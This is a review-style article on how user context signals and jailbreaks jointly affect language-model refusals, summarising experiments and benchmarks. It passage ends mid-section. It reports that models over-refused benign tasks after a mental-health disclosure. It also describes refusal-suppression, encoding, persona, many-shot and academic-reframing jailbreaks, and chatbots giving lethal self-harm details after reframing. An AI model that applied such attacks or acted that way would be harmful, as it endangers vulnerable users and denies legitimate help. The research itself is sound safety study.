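# How User Context and Jailbreak Pressure Interact in Language Model Safeguards

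## What user context signals, jailbreaks and interaction effects are

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests, mostly those for help with causing harm. Whether a model refuses depends on the request and on the rest of the text the model receives. That text may include a *user context signal*, which is information about the user, such as an age, an occupation or an illness. It may also include a *jailbreak*, which is a prompt intended to get around the refusal. Researchers have studied each influence at length and the two together much less, although a real conversation can easily contain both.

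In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave harmful tasks to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search to carry out a job in several steps. In one version, the task followed a short biography ending with "I have a mental health condition." In another, a jailbreak came between the biography and the task. DeepSeek 3.2, an open model, refused 47.7% of the harmful tasks with no biography and 61.9% with the biography and the disclosure, though the biography alone accounted for most of that rise. With the jailbreak added, the model refused none of the tasks, with or without the disclosure. The jailbreak may have overridden the caution that the disclosure produced, or it may have lowered refusals so far that the disclosure still had an effect but the refusal rate could no longer show it.

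### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large corpus, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse certain requests. In its simplest form the last step shows the model harmful queries paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum of two losses, a loss being the penalty for departing from the target answer:

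L = α · Σ loss(harmful query, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ loss(harmless query, helpful answer)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A high α makes the model harder to attack but risks more over-refusal (declining legitimate requests).

This objective doesn't mark which words make a query harmful, so the model also learned to associate the ordinary wording in harmful queries with refusal. Xue and colleagues tested this by removing the harmful part of the training queries and keeping the rest, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before refusal training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless queries. After training, it refused 71.4% of them with α at 0.2 and all of them with α at 1. At the lower setting, it also refused 45.4% of loose paraphrases that dropped several of the original details.

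Some *protective cues*, the context signals that make a model more cautious, may work this way. A mention of mental illness could be similar enough to training queries about self-harm that the model refuses, even though no one intended it to. This is a guess, because the experiment did not include statements about the user.

User context may affect a model's response more directly by changing what the user seems to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI had traditionally trained its models to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to want. They gave o3, which was trained this way, two versions of a question about pyrotechnic ignition that asked for the same information. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more like a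 plan. If a change in tone can affect whether the model answers, a sentence about who is asking plausibly can too.

OpenAI's replacement method, which it used in GPT-5, grades the answer instead of the request. The reward is r = h · s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each from 0 to 1, so a plainly unsafe answer receives no reward however helpful it is. User context still matters under the accompanying policy. The model should decline when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be permissible.

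*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three open models with eight or nine billion parameters, and found that how the models computed refusal depended on the method as well as the data. This is one reason to expect the same cue to affect different models to different degrees.

A *safeguard* is anything that keeps a model from carrying out harmful requests, and trained refusal is only one kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also lists safeguards outside the trained model, including classifiers that monitor its internal activity while it writes and scans of certain conversations that can block an output. OpenAI ran the card's jailbreak tests without this full set, so the results describe the model rather than the product. Separate filters can also over-refuse. For example, Anthropic expected the classifiers around its 2026 model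 Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless uses.

### Why one prompt can push both ways

The standard account of jailbreaks comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), written soon after ChatGPT's release. A safety-trained model has learned to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these objectives can conflict. A jailbreak can exploit the conflict by making refusal go strongly against the first two. Wei et al. named this failure *competing objectives*.

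Wei and colleagues' clearest demonstration is the refusal-suppressing attack, which adds rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal. They argue that following these rules makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, so it begins an answer. Its training to predict text then makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. In a test on 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 25% with the attack and 3% without it. When the researchers inverted the rules to encourage apologies and caveats, the figure fell to zero. The inverted prompt had much the same length and layout, so the attack's effect is hard to attribute to clutter in the prompt.

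On this view, a jailbreak adds pressure to comply without removing the reasons to refuse. A single prompt can then contain a harmful request and a protective cue, which both favour refusal, and an attack that favours compliance. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges this tension in its rules for its models, describing harmful instructions as "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm".

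Wei and colleagues proposed a second failure, *mismatched generalization*, in which the model can understand a kind of input that its safety training never covered. GPT-4 answered 34% of the same requests when they were written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoded requests. When objectives compete, a cue about the user can strengthen the model's learned tendency to refuse, but the cue may have no effect if the attack never triggers that tendency.

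A *persona attack* asks the model to play a role or act within a scenario where complying seems appropriate. A *many-shot attack* fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and its success rate rises predictably with the number of examples.

A jailbreak can also make a model more likely to refuse. One popular role-play prompt drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on 75% of the 32 requests and from Claude v1.3 on none. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play, and the model refused even a harmless request placed in the same prompt, so it was reacting to the jailbreak itself.

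The researchers could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so all this evidence comes from outside the models. They argued that scale alone would not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train for. Robustness has nonetheless improved. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits new training techniques with making that model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship of two months earlier. This is compatible with the 2023 argument, which was about scale, but it means the 2023 success rates can't be assumed to hold for newer models.

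### Who controls the signal

Context signals that users type themselves take little effort, may be false, and can be hard to distinguish from attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes phrases such as "for educational purposes" as a way to exploit competing objectives, yet a teacher might truthfully send the model the same text.

Memory is a less direct signal. Some assistants store facts from earlier conversations and reuse them, so something a user disclosed months ago can accompany today's request without the user thinking of it. Yildirim simulated this by placing the biography in the prompt, but cautions that real memory systems might have different effects.

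The *system prompt* holds standing instructions, usually from the company that deploys the model, that come before the conversation. It might state, for example, that the users are schoolchildren. Its position gives it weight. OpenAI, for instance, assigns each instruction a level of authority and trains its models to put higher levels first when instructions conflict. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats this background as a separate variable. Earlier work had written attack success as a function of the model and the attack, ASR(m, a). The paper adds s, the state that prior context has put the model in, to give ASR(m, a, s). Its experiments set s with system prompts that gave the model a personality, and kept the attack fixed. Such a prompt is related to a user context signal, but it describes the assistant rather than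 the user. It also differs from a persona attack, because the role is part of the setting and was not written to obtain compliance.

Finally, the provider may infer something that the user never stated. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses the age of a ChatGPT account, its hours of use, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age to estimate whether the user is under 18. If the model estimates that the user is a minor, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. When OpenAI is unsure, ChatGPT defaults to the safer setting. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the prediction can override the date of birth a user has given. Adults misclassified as minors can have the restrictions lifted by providing a selfie or an identity document.

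How much a jailbreak test matters in practice depends on who controls the signal. A deliberate attacker can delete a personal disclosure before sending the prompt, so whether that cue survives the jailbreak hardly matters in that case. But they cannot delete an age prediction or, in the usual threat model, change the system prompt. Whether protective cues survive therefore matters most when the attacker cannot control them, and when users paste in a jailbreak they found online while their personal details are stored in memory.

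### Measuring an interaction

An *interaction* exists when the effect of one factor depends on whether another is present. The simplest design that can detect one is two by two, in which researchers run the same requests with neither addition, with only the cue, with only the attack, and with both. They then record an outcome, such as the *refusal rate* (the share of tasks the model declines) or the *attack success rate* (the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer). AgentHarm, the benchmark from which Yildirim took the tasks, also grades how fully an agent carried out each task, from 0 to 1. This *harm score* can be low even when the refusal rate is low, because an agent may accept a task and then fail to complete it.

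The *interaction contrast* compares the cue's effect in the two settings:

(attack with cue − attack without cue) − (no attack with cue − no attack without cue)

A contrast of zero means that the cue has the same effect with or without an attack. When the contrast is calculated from refusal rates and the cue is protective, a negative value means that the cue has less effect under attack.

Whether a cue has the same effect with and without an attack depends on how the effect is measured. In a hypothetical example, a cue raises refusals from 50% to 60% without an attack, and the refusal rate under attack starts at 10%. If the effect is measured in percentage points, the same effect under attack would raise refusals by ten points, to 20%. Another common measure is the change in *log-odds*. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale that stretches out the regions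 near 0 and 1. Going from 50% to 60% raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.405. The log-odds of 10% is −2.197, and adding 0.405 gives −1.792, which converts back to about 14.3%.

| | Without cue | With cue | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50% | 60% | +10 | +0.405 |
| Attack | 10% | 14.3% | +4.3 | +0.405 |
| Interaction contrast | | | −5.7 | 0 |

Under attack, the cue's effect falls by more than half in percentage points but stays the same in log-odds. If the cue had kept its ten-point effect under attack, raising refusals from 10% to 20%, the contrast in points would be zero and the log-odds effect would have doubled. When measured as a ratio, the cue in the table looks stronger under attack, because it multiplies refusals by 1.43 with the attack and by 1.2 without it.

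"Non-additive" therefore has a clear meaning only when the scale is named. Percentage points measure changes in the share of requests refused, which a company needs to know before it relies on a cue. Log-odds suit the idea that several influences add up inside the model before it answers. An interaction holds on every scale only when the cue's effect reverses. If a cue raises the refusal rate without an attack and lowers it under one, no rescaling that preserves the order of the rates will remove the interaction.

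Rates near 0% or 100% also make effects harder to detect because they leave little room for change. These are *floor and ceiling effects*. In Yildirim's data, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 94.3% of harmful tasks with no biography and 95.5% with the biography and disclosure, a difference of two tasks in 176. The same change in log-odds would raise a 50% refusal rate to about 56%, though a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. Park and colleagues found a floor effect. Harmful requests without an attack succeeded 0% of the time in every state they tested, so if a personality made the model safer, the effect could be seen only under attack.

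DeepSeek 3.2 also refused no tasks under the jailbreak, with or without the biography and disclosure. Its interaction contrast is −14.2 percentage points, because the biography and disclosure raised the refusal rate by 14.2 points without the jailbreak and by nothing with it. The contrast can't be computed in log-odds, because a rate of zero has no finite log-odds. Suppose the model's true refusal rate under the jailbreak was 0.1%, and the biography and disclosure kept their full log-odds effect of about 0.58. The rate would rise to about 0.18%, and two runs of 176 tasks, one at each rate, would more likely than not contain no refusals. The observed zeros therefore can't distinguish a jailbreak that leaves the effect intact from one that removes it.

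## The view that jailbreak pressure overrides protective cues

On this view, a jailbreak influences the model more strongly than a protective cue does, so the caution the cue produces disappears once someone attacks the model. A protective cue such as a remark about the user's health is short and makes no demand, while a jailbreak directly targets refusal, and people tend to share jailbreaks that have already worked. If the cue works only by making the model more likely to refuse, an attack that suppresses refusal will also suppress the cue's effect.

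A jailbreak could override a protective cue in two ways. It could *erase* the cue's effect, so that the model behaves the same with or without it. Or it could *outweigh* the cue, so that the cue still makes the model safer under attack, but not as safe as it was before the attack. Outweighing is the weaker claim, but it's enough to make a cue a poor safeguard. Yildirim's experiment, published in March 2026, is relevant to both claims.

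### The experiment

The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2025 to test whether agents will carry out malicious tasks. The benchmark also includes benign counterparts of its harmful tasks. Yildirim ran all 176 tasks in three forms: benign, harmful, and harmful with a jailbreak. The jailbreak combined a refusal-suppressing prompt, of the type Wei and colleagues had studied in 2023, with a claim that the request was fictional.

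Yildirim tested each form with three user contexts. The first had no biography, the second opened with a few sentences about a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels, and the third added the sentence disclosing a mental health condition to that same biography. Yildirim kept the biography dull to separate the effect of saying anything about the user from the effect of the disclosure.

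The experiment tested eight models under all nine combinations, for a total of 12,672 runs. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT 5-mini and GPT 5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and DeepSeek 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since.

A ninth model, GPT-4o, graded each run against a rubric written for that task and gave a harm score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for partial completion. On benign tasks, the same score measures usefulness. GPT-4o did not see the user contexts, so the disclosure could not influence the grade directly. Some rubrics contain narrow checks that even a successful run can fail, so a model that never refuses will still score below 100%. A separate check counted a run as a refusal if the agent refused at any point, even after it had started using its tools.

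Every model faced the same tasks in every condition, so Yildirim could compare results task by task. For harm scores, a permutation test randomly flipped the sign of each task's difference many times to see how often chance alone would produce an average difference as large as the real one. For refusals, McNemar's test used only the tasks that a model refused in one condition and accepted in the other. With eight models and many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so Yildirim applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. A result survives correction if its adjusted p-value is below 0.05.

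### Where the jailbreak worked

The best evidence for this view comes from DeepSeek 3.2. Without a jailbreak, the biography and disclosure together lowered the model's harm score from 38.9% to 29.2%, a drop that remained significant after correction. With the jailbreak, the score rose to 85.3% when there was no biography and stayed above 83% in all three user contexts. The model also scored 7.4 points higher on jailbroken harmful tasks than on the benign ones, so there is little sign of remaining reluctance.

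DeepSeek's refusals were already at zero under attack, but its harm score could still fall. With the biography and disclosure, it fell by only 1.6 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.6 to a rise of 1.4). This is better evidence that jailbreak pressure overrides the cue than the absence of refusals is, but it isn't decisive. If the cue lowers harm scores mainly by making the model refuse, a model that has stopped refusing has few other ways to score lower.

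Without a biography, GPT 5.2 was the only other model whose harm score the jailbreak reliably raised, from 10.1% to 23.7%. With the biography and disclosure added, its score under the jailbreak was about 19.7%, still nearly double the 10.1% it scored with neither cue nor jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore outweighed the cue but did not erase its effect. The generic biography alone lowered GPT 5.2's score by 6.5 points under the jailbreak, a reduction that remained significant after correction, and by only 2.3 points without the jailbreak, a reduction that did not.

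The GPT 5.2 results also show that the refusal rate alone can hide a jailbreak's effect. The jailbreak more than doubled the harm score, even though the refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 56.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The extra harm came from the model completing more of the tasks it accepted.

### Where it didn't

The jailbreak did not raise harm in the three Claude models. Haiku 4.5's score dropped from 10.2% to 4.3%, and the scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 moved by less than one point. Adding the biography and disclosure then lowered Sonnet's score under the jailbreak from 13.1% to 4.7%, and Haiku refused all 176 tasks. GPT 5-mini refused 70.5% of the jailbroken tasks, compared with 44.3% of harmful tasks without the jailbreak. These results don't support the view, but they are weak evidence against it, because a jailbreak that doesn't increase compliance hasn't put much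 pressure on the cue.

A defender of the view can fairly say that the attack was too weak. Yildirim calls it lightweight and used the same text on every model, whereas an adaptive attacker would have tried something else on Claude. Attackers choose which attacks to use, so the results that matter for a safeguard are those for the attacks that work. But we can conclude from this only that a cue will not stop a good attack, not whether a stronger attack on Claude would have erased the cue's effect or left some of it in place.

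Gemini 3 Flash's results are harder to reconcile with this view, because the jailbreak neither erased nor outweighed the protective cue. The jailbreak alone lowered the refusal rate from 35.2% to 26.7%, a drop that remained significant after correction. Adding the biography and disclosure under the jailbreak raised refusals to 40.9%, higher than with no attack and no cue, and lowered the harm score from 55.9% to 43.8%. That score is still too high to call the model safe, but most of the harm was present before the attack.

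Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite effect. Under the jailbreak, adding the biography and disclosure raised its harm score from 22.8% to 27.7%, and the increase remained significant after correction. Its refusal rate also rose, from 44.9% to 53.4%. If refused runs scored zero, the average score on the tasks it accepted rose from about 41% to about 59%, so the model accepted fewer harmful tasks but carried them out more fully. Yildirim offers no explanation beyond noting that the effects differ by model.

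The paper's appendix wrongly lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models whose harm scores fell, but the appendix table and the main text both show a rise. The appendix also describes harm scores as rising from benign to harmful tasks, while the table shows steep falls in every model, so the tables are safer to rely on than the appendix's descriptions of them.

### How much of the effect is the disclosure?

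The mental health disclosure named in the paper's title had a smaller effect than the biography that came before it. The table gives each model's starting harm score in per cent, followed by the change in percentage points from adding the generic biography and the further change from adding the disclosure. Asterisks mark changes that remained significant after correction.

| Model | Harmful, no bio | Add bio | Add disclosure | Jailbroken, no bio | Add bio | Add disclosure |
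|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 38.9 | −6.8* | −2.9 | 85.3 | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8 | −4.9 | −1.8 | 55.9 | −4.4 | −7.7* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.3 | +0.7 | −2.4 | 22.8 | +5.2* | −0.2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 10.1 | −2.3 | +0.9 | 23.7 | −6.5* | +2.6 |
| GPT 5-mini | 16.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 13.2 | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.7 | −2.4 | −1.5 | 13.1 | −6.6* | −1.8* |
| Haiku 4.5 | 10.2 | −2.3 | −1.5 | 4.3 | −3.0* | −1.3 |
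| Opus 4.5 | 5.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 5.8 | −3.0* | +0.3 |

Including the benign tasks, Yildirim made 24 comparisons of harm scores with and without the disclosure sentence. Only two differences remained significant after correction, in Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.5. Both were reductions in harm under the jailbreak, the reverse of what the view predicts. None of the 24 matching comparisons of refusal rates remained significant. The study therefore did not find a protective effect of mental health disclosure that the jailbreak then removed. In DeepSeek, the model that best fits that description, most of the protection came from a few sentences about an office job and some hobbies.

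It is unclear why those sentences should make a model more careful. Yildirim offers three possible mechanisms for the disclosure. The model may treat it as a sign of vulnerability and apply stricter rules, a separate safety layer may react to particular words, or the extra text may change how much weight the model gives to the surrounding instructions. Only the last could easily apply to a biography that mentions nothing sensitive.

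To test whether other health disclosures had the same effect as mental health, Yildirim replaced it with a chronic health condition or a physical disability and reran the benign and harmful tasks on DeepSeek 3.2, GPT 5.2 and Sonnet 4.5. On benign tasks, neither alternative reliably changed the scores, while the mental health sentence lowered them by 3.6 points in DeepSeek and 5.0 in Sonnet. Those two drops are borderline, since they remained significant after correction across these three models but not in the main analysis, which corrected across eight. On harmful tasks, the physical disability sentence had the clearest effect, lowering DeepSeek's score by 4.6 points compared with 2.9 for mental health, but no direct comparison between disclosures showed a reliable difference. The models may react to mental health in particular on benign tasks, but there is little sign of this on harmful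 ones. Yildirim did not repeat this check with the jailbreak.

These points limit what we can conclude from the DeepSeek result. A jailbreak removed, or at least hid, the effect of a weak and largely accidental cue. A cue that a developer has trained the model to act on, such as an estimate that the user is a child, might withstand a jailbreak better. The study also tested only one wording of the disclosure and relied on a single judge model, which may misjudge borderline or heavily hedged answers.

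### The cost on harmless tasks

The cue also made models refuse more benign tasks, especially the models that kept its protection under attack. Without a jailbreak, telling Opus 4.5 about the user mainly increased its refusals of legitimate work. It refused 27.8% of benign tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the biography and 46.0% with both the biography and the disclosure. Its score on those tasks fell from 59.5% to 44.6%. On harmful tasks, the same additions raised its refusals by only 1.1 points, since it was already refusing nearly everything.

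Haiku 4.5 followed the same pattern, with benign refusals rising from 19.3% to 32.4%. GPT 5.2's score on benign tasks fell by 10.4 points, though its refusals did not reliably rise. DeepSeek 3.2 showed neither effect reliably. Its protection interfered least with benign tasks among the eight models, but was also the most completely lost under jailbreak pressure.

If jailbreaks generally erased a cue's effect, this trade would look bad, because honest users with a biography on file would face extra refusals that attackers would avoid by pasting in a jailbreak prompt. The main reason to keep the cue would then be its effect on people who make harmful requests without trying to get around a refusal. There may be many such people, but AgentHarm doesn't measure how many.

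### A disclosure of self-harm followed by a new frame

A mental health condition has no obvious bearing on most of AgentHarm's tasks. In other conversations, the disclosure makes the request dangerous, as when a user who has said they want to die asks about medicines. If a model answers because the user has since called the question research or fiction, it puts the user at risk, and the consequences are more serious than anything in Yildirim's data.

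Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, tested this on six chatbots. The user began each conversation by clearly stating an intent, to self-harm in one script and to die by suicide in the other. The chatbots at first offered support and directed the user to help, as their developers would want. The user then presented the same questions as academic, without taking back the earlier statement.

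Four of the six systems failed in the self-harm script: the paid version of ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only the paid version of ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity failed in the suicide script, but both gave detailed information, some of it tailored to a particular person, that a practising doctor confirmed could be lethal. Pi and the free version of ChatGPT-4o did not fail in either script.

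The failure counts are less reliable than they appear. The researchers set no threshold for what counted as a failure, and Claude's failure consisted of general academic information with no explicit methods. They write in the introduction that five models failed in at least one script, but their table shows four. They also adjusted the wording slightly for some models. With two scripts and six chatbots, the study shows that this failure can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

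Schoene and Canca's study also can't show whether the academic frame erased the cue, because it had no condition without a disclosure. They compared the chatbots' responses to a disclosure before and after adding the frame, but they did not ask the academic questions alone. If a chatbot would have given the same answers to those questions without a disclosure, the disclosure had stopped making any difference. If it would have given more information, some of the caution survived. The study also lacks a baseline with neither a disclosure nor the academic frame.

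Their own reading is close to the view in this section. They think it unlikely that the models had forgotten the disclosure, because the models' memory seemed to work in the rest of each conversation. They suggest instead that the models gave more weight to the academic frame than to the stated intent, but they can't confirm this because they had no access to the models' internals.

Schoene and Canca argue that a disclosure of serious and imminent risk should switch on protections that are much harder to switch off. They acknowledge that a person could avoid these protections by never disclosing anything and giving a false purpose from the start. This objection is decisive for a deliberate attacker, but less convincing for someone in crisis, who may disclose first and rephrase later without thinking of it as an attack. Suicidal impulses can also pass, and Schoene and Canca point out that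 delay and distraction can prevent harm. A safeguard that slows down less determined people may therefore be worth having, even if others could defeat it.

### When the pressure is only length

A cue can also lose its effect without any reframing. In August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. Its example was a user who is referred to a hotline after first mentioning suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period gets an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures, but it could see the real conversations.

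The statement doesn't explain the mechanism. The disclosure may influence the model less as more text follows it. The conversation may also start to work somewhat like a many-shot attack, with each helpful reply making the next one more likely. Repeating the disclosure should help if its influence is fading, but might do little against the many-shot effect.

Other researchers have also found failures in long conversations, but not all of these fit the view. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng and Kang (2026) tested three leading models in long mental health dialogues, some with a fixed progression of pressure and some with probes that adapted to the replies. The models mostly broke their boundaries by making definite promises or assuring the user that there was no risk. Cheng and Kang attribute this to the models' attempts to comfort the user. If so, nothing had overridden the cue, because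 the user's distress was still affecting the models, though it was producing the wrong behaviour.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) reports much higher failure rates. Its adversarial counselling conversations drew out harmful behaviour between 91.4% and 99.7% of the time across eight models. The method searches repeatedly for conversations that go wrong, so these rates measure how easily a persistent search can find a failure, not how often ordinary users meet one. Conventional jailbreaks adapted to the same categories of harm found fewer failures, which suggests that testing only known jailbreaks would make the models look safer than they are.

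Safeguards may not have to degrade in long conversations, at least when a separate component monitors risk. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system that is separate from the companion model and assesses risk over the whole conversation instead of message by message. Its performance showed no significant decline as conversations got longer. This doesn't rule out a small decline, but it suggests that the problem comes partly from using one model as both a good companion and a risk assessor.

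### What changed by 2026

OpenAI has since worked on the weakness it described. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an update had cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI put the model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a further update, which trained ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of risk when interpreting a later request. Safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. If the 50% is a relative rise in safe responses, it can't have started from the 95% in the October tests, so the May tests must have been much harder. OpenAI gave no starting rates,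 so we can't tell from these gains how often the model still fails.

The same update introduced *safety summaries*. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a separate model writes a short factual note, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations for a limited time. ChatGPT can therefore still take a user's disclosure into account if the user starts a new chat and asks the same question under an academic heading. With the summaries and related training, safe responses across conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI did not report how well the summaries work when a user tries a jailbreak.

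Anthropic's results have been less steady. In December 2025, Anthropic reported appropriate responses in 86% of multi-turn suicide and self-harm scenarios for Opus 4.5, 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1. According to *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview scored 94% and Opus 4.6 scored 64%. It would be surprising if Opus had become so much worse between versions 4.5 and 4.6. The summary links the improvement to updated graders, which now check for elements such as a crisis referral, so scores from different cards probably aren't directly comparable.

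The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 then reported "some regressions" in discussions of suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic says it largely dealt with by changing the system prompt of its chatbot, claude.ai. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled multi-turn conversations about as well as Mythos 5, and that safety instructions in the system prompt again improved its handling of harm. Such instructions protect people who use claude.ai, but another company building a product on the same model would have to write its own.

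Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a broader outside evaluation in August 2026, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It paired 157 simulated users in crisis with 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, and automated judges scored the results for 14 behaviours that clinical experts had helped define. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce did not find the consumer chatbots generally safer than the same models accessed through the developers' APIs, apart from their banners pointing to crisis resources. That finding fits poorly with Anthropic's account of its system prompt, although a general comparison across companies could easily miss an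 improvement in one product.

The remaining failures are close to the ones the view describes. Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about their own, and would occasionally help with farewell notes. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026), "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task." These users had given the model a practical task and were not necessarily trying to get around its safeguards.

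Missed signs can't be the whole explanation, because helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. Axios describes models that urge the user to seek support and also supply the material the user asked for. Older models more often supplied it without expressing concern. The cue clearly affects the mixed replies, since the model wouldn't otherwise mention support, but not enough to stop the model from doing the task. A study that recorded only whether the model refused would count such a reply as plain compliance and understate the cue's effect.

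In October 2026, the data company Scale AI tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports that in 35% of the conversations the models correctly identified the user's distress but did not refer them to a crisis line or similar resource. This happened most in conversations of several turns, where the models tended to offer sympathy instead. A jailbreak would have had no protective response to override in these cases, because recognising the distress had not led the models to give one.

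## The view that user context can loosen safeguards as well as tighten them

Some researchers doubt that user context protects anyone by itself. A model infers a user's intent from information about the user, and a wrong inference can make it too permissive or too cautious. It may answer a dangerous question because the user's record mentions pottery classes, or refuse a harmless one because the record mentions depression. Yildirim found extra refusals of benign tasks after a mental health disclosure.

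If this view is right, a company can't make a model safer simply by telling it more about the user. Some of the context already in a prompt may help an attacker.

### Early evidence from user personas

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model's representation of its user affects refusal. The main experiments gave Llama 2 13B, an open chat model from Meta, 100 harmful requests that another model had reworded to sound less blatant. With no information about the user, Llama answered or began to answer 39% of them.

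The researchers then changed the apparent user, sometimes by placing about 100 first-person statements, such as "I value intellectual integrity," before the request. They also used *activation steering*, which adds or subtracts a pattern in the model's internal activity while it processes a request. They found each pattern by comparing the model's activity for users with and without a trait. Ordinary users can't steer activations, but the method let the researchers change how the model represented the user without the user claiming anything.

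The written statements mostly made the model more cautious. Most unflattering descriptions lowered the response rate, and of the four flattering ones, only curiosity clearly raised it. Steering could move the rate in either direction. Subtracting the pattern for selfishness raised it by about a third, to 52%, while steering directly away from refusal raised it by only 7.7%. The researchers also looked inside the model and found that some personas led it to interpret dangerous requests more charitably.

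Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model discounts virtues users claim for themselves. But a hundred statements of good character are an unusual way to open a conversation, and a shorter introduction might work differently. The human raters also agreed only modestly on which answers were harmful. Still, the results suggest that a background that only implies the user is trustworthy could affect a model more than an explicit claim.

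### Intent legitimation

Stored memories can provide that sort of background. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) uses the term *intent legitimation* for cases where truthful, harmless memories lead a model to infer a harmless purpose behind a harmful request. In one example, a user asks how to alter a pottery kiln so it can destroy identifying marks on metal. GPT-4o-mini refused when it had no memories of the user, but when it had memories of hiking, cycling and family camping trips, it treated the request as a creative project and began to help.

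PS-Bench has ten fictional users with long histories of everyday conversation, adapted from the LoCoMo dataset. A memory system extracts information from these conversations, stores it and retrieves three memories for each new request. The 750 harmful requests come mostly from older safety benchmarks and cover eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and hate speech. For comparison, each model also answered the requests with the same prompt template but without the user information.

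Guo and colleagues combined five models with five memory systems: LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU. An automatic judge marked an answer as harmful if it accepted the request's premise and gave usable details. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of 160 sampled answers. The researchers call the share of harmful answers the attack success rate, although the basic test involves no jailbreak. The table gives this rate as a percentage, averaged over users and categories.

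| Model | No memories | Lowest with memories | Highest with memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5 (A-Mem) | 29.3 (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 (Mem0) | 29.7 (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 (Mem0) | 24.9 (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 (Mem0) | 22.2 (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 (Mem0) | 30.9 (LDAgent) |

The average rate rose in all 25 combinations, by 15.8% to 243.7% of the starting rate, or 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points. Low starting rates inflate the largest relative increases, but the models also differ in log-odds, which rose by 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 and by 1.51 for DeepSeek with LDAgent. The share of self-harm requests that DeepSeek answered harmfully rose from 1% to between 20.4% and 39.8%, depending on the memory system.

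Some categories improved. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, gave fewer harmful answers about abuse with four of the five memory systems. Some requests are also borderline, such as a question about whether to take up sex work, and engaging with them isn't clearly a failure. This is less true of self-harm, where the published example is a direct request for a way to die.

### Memories without jailbreaks

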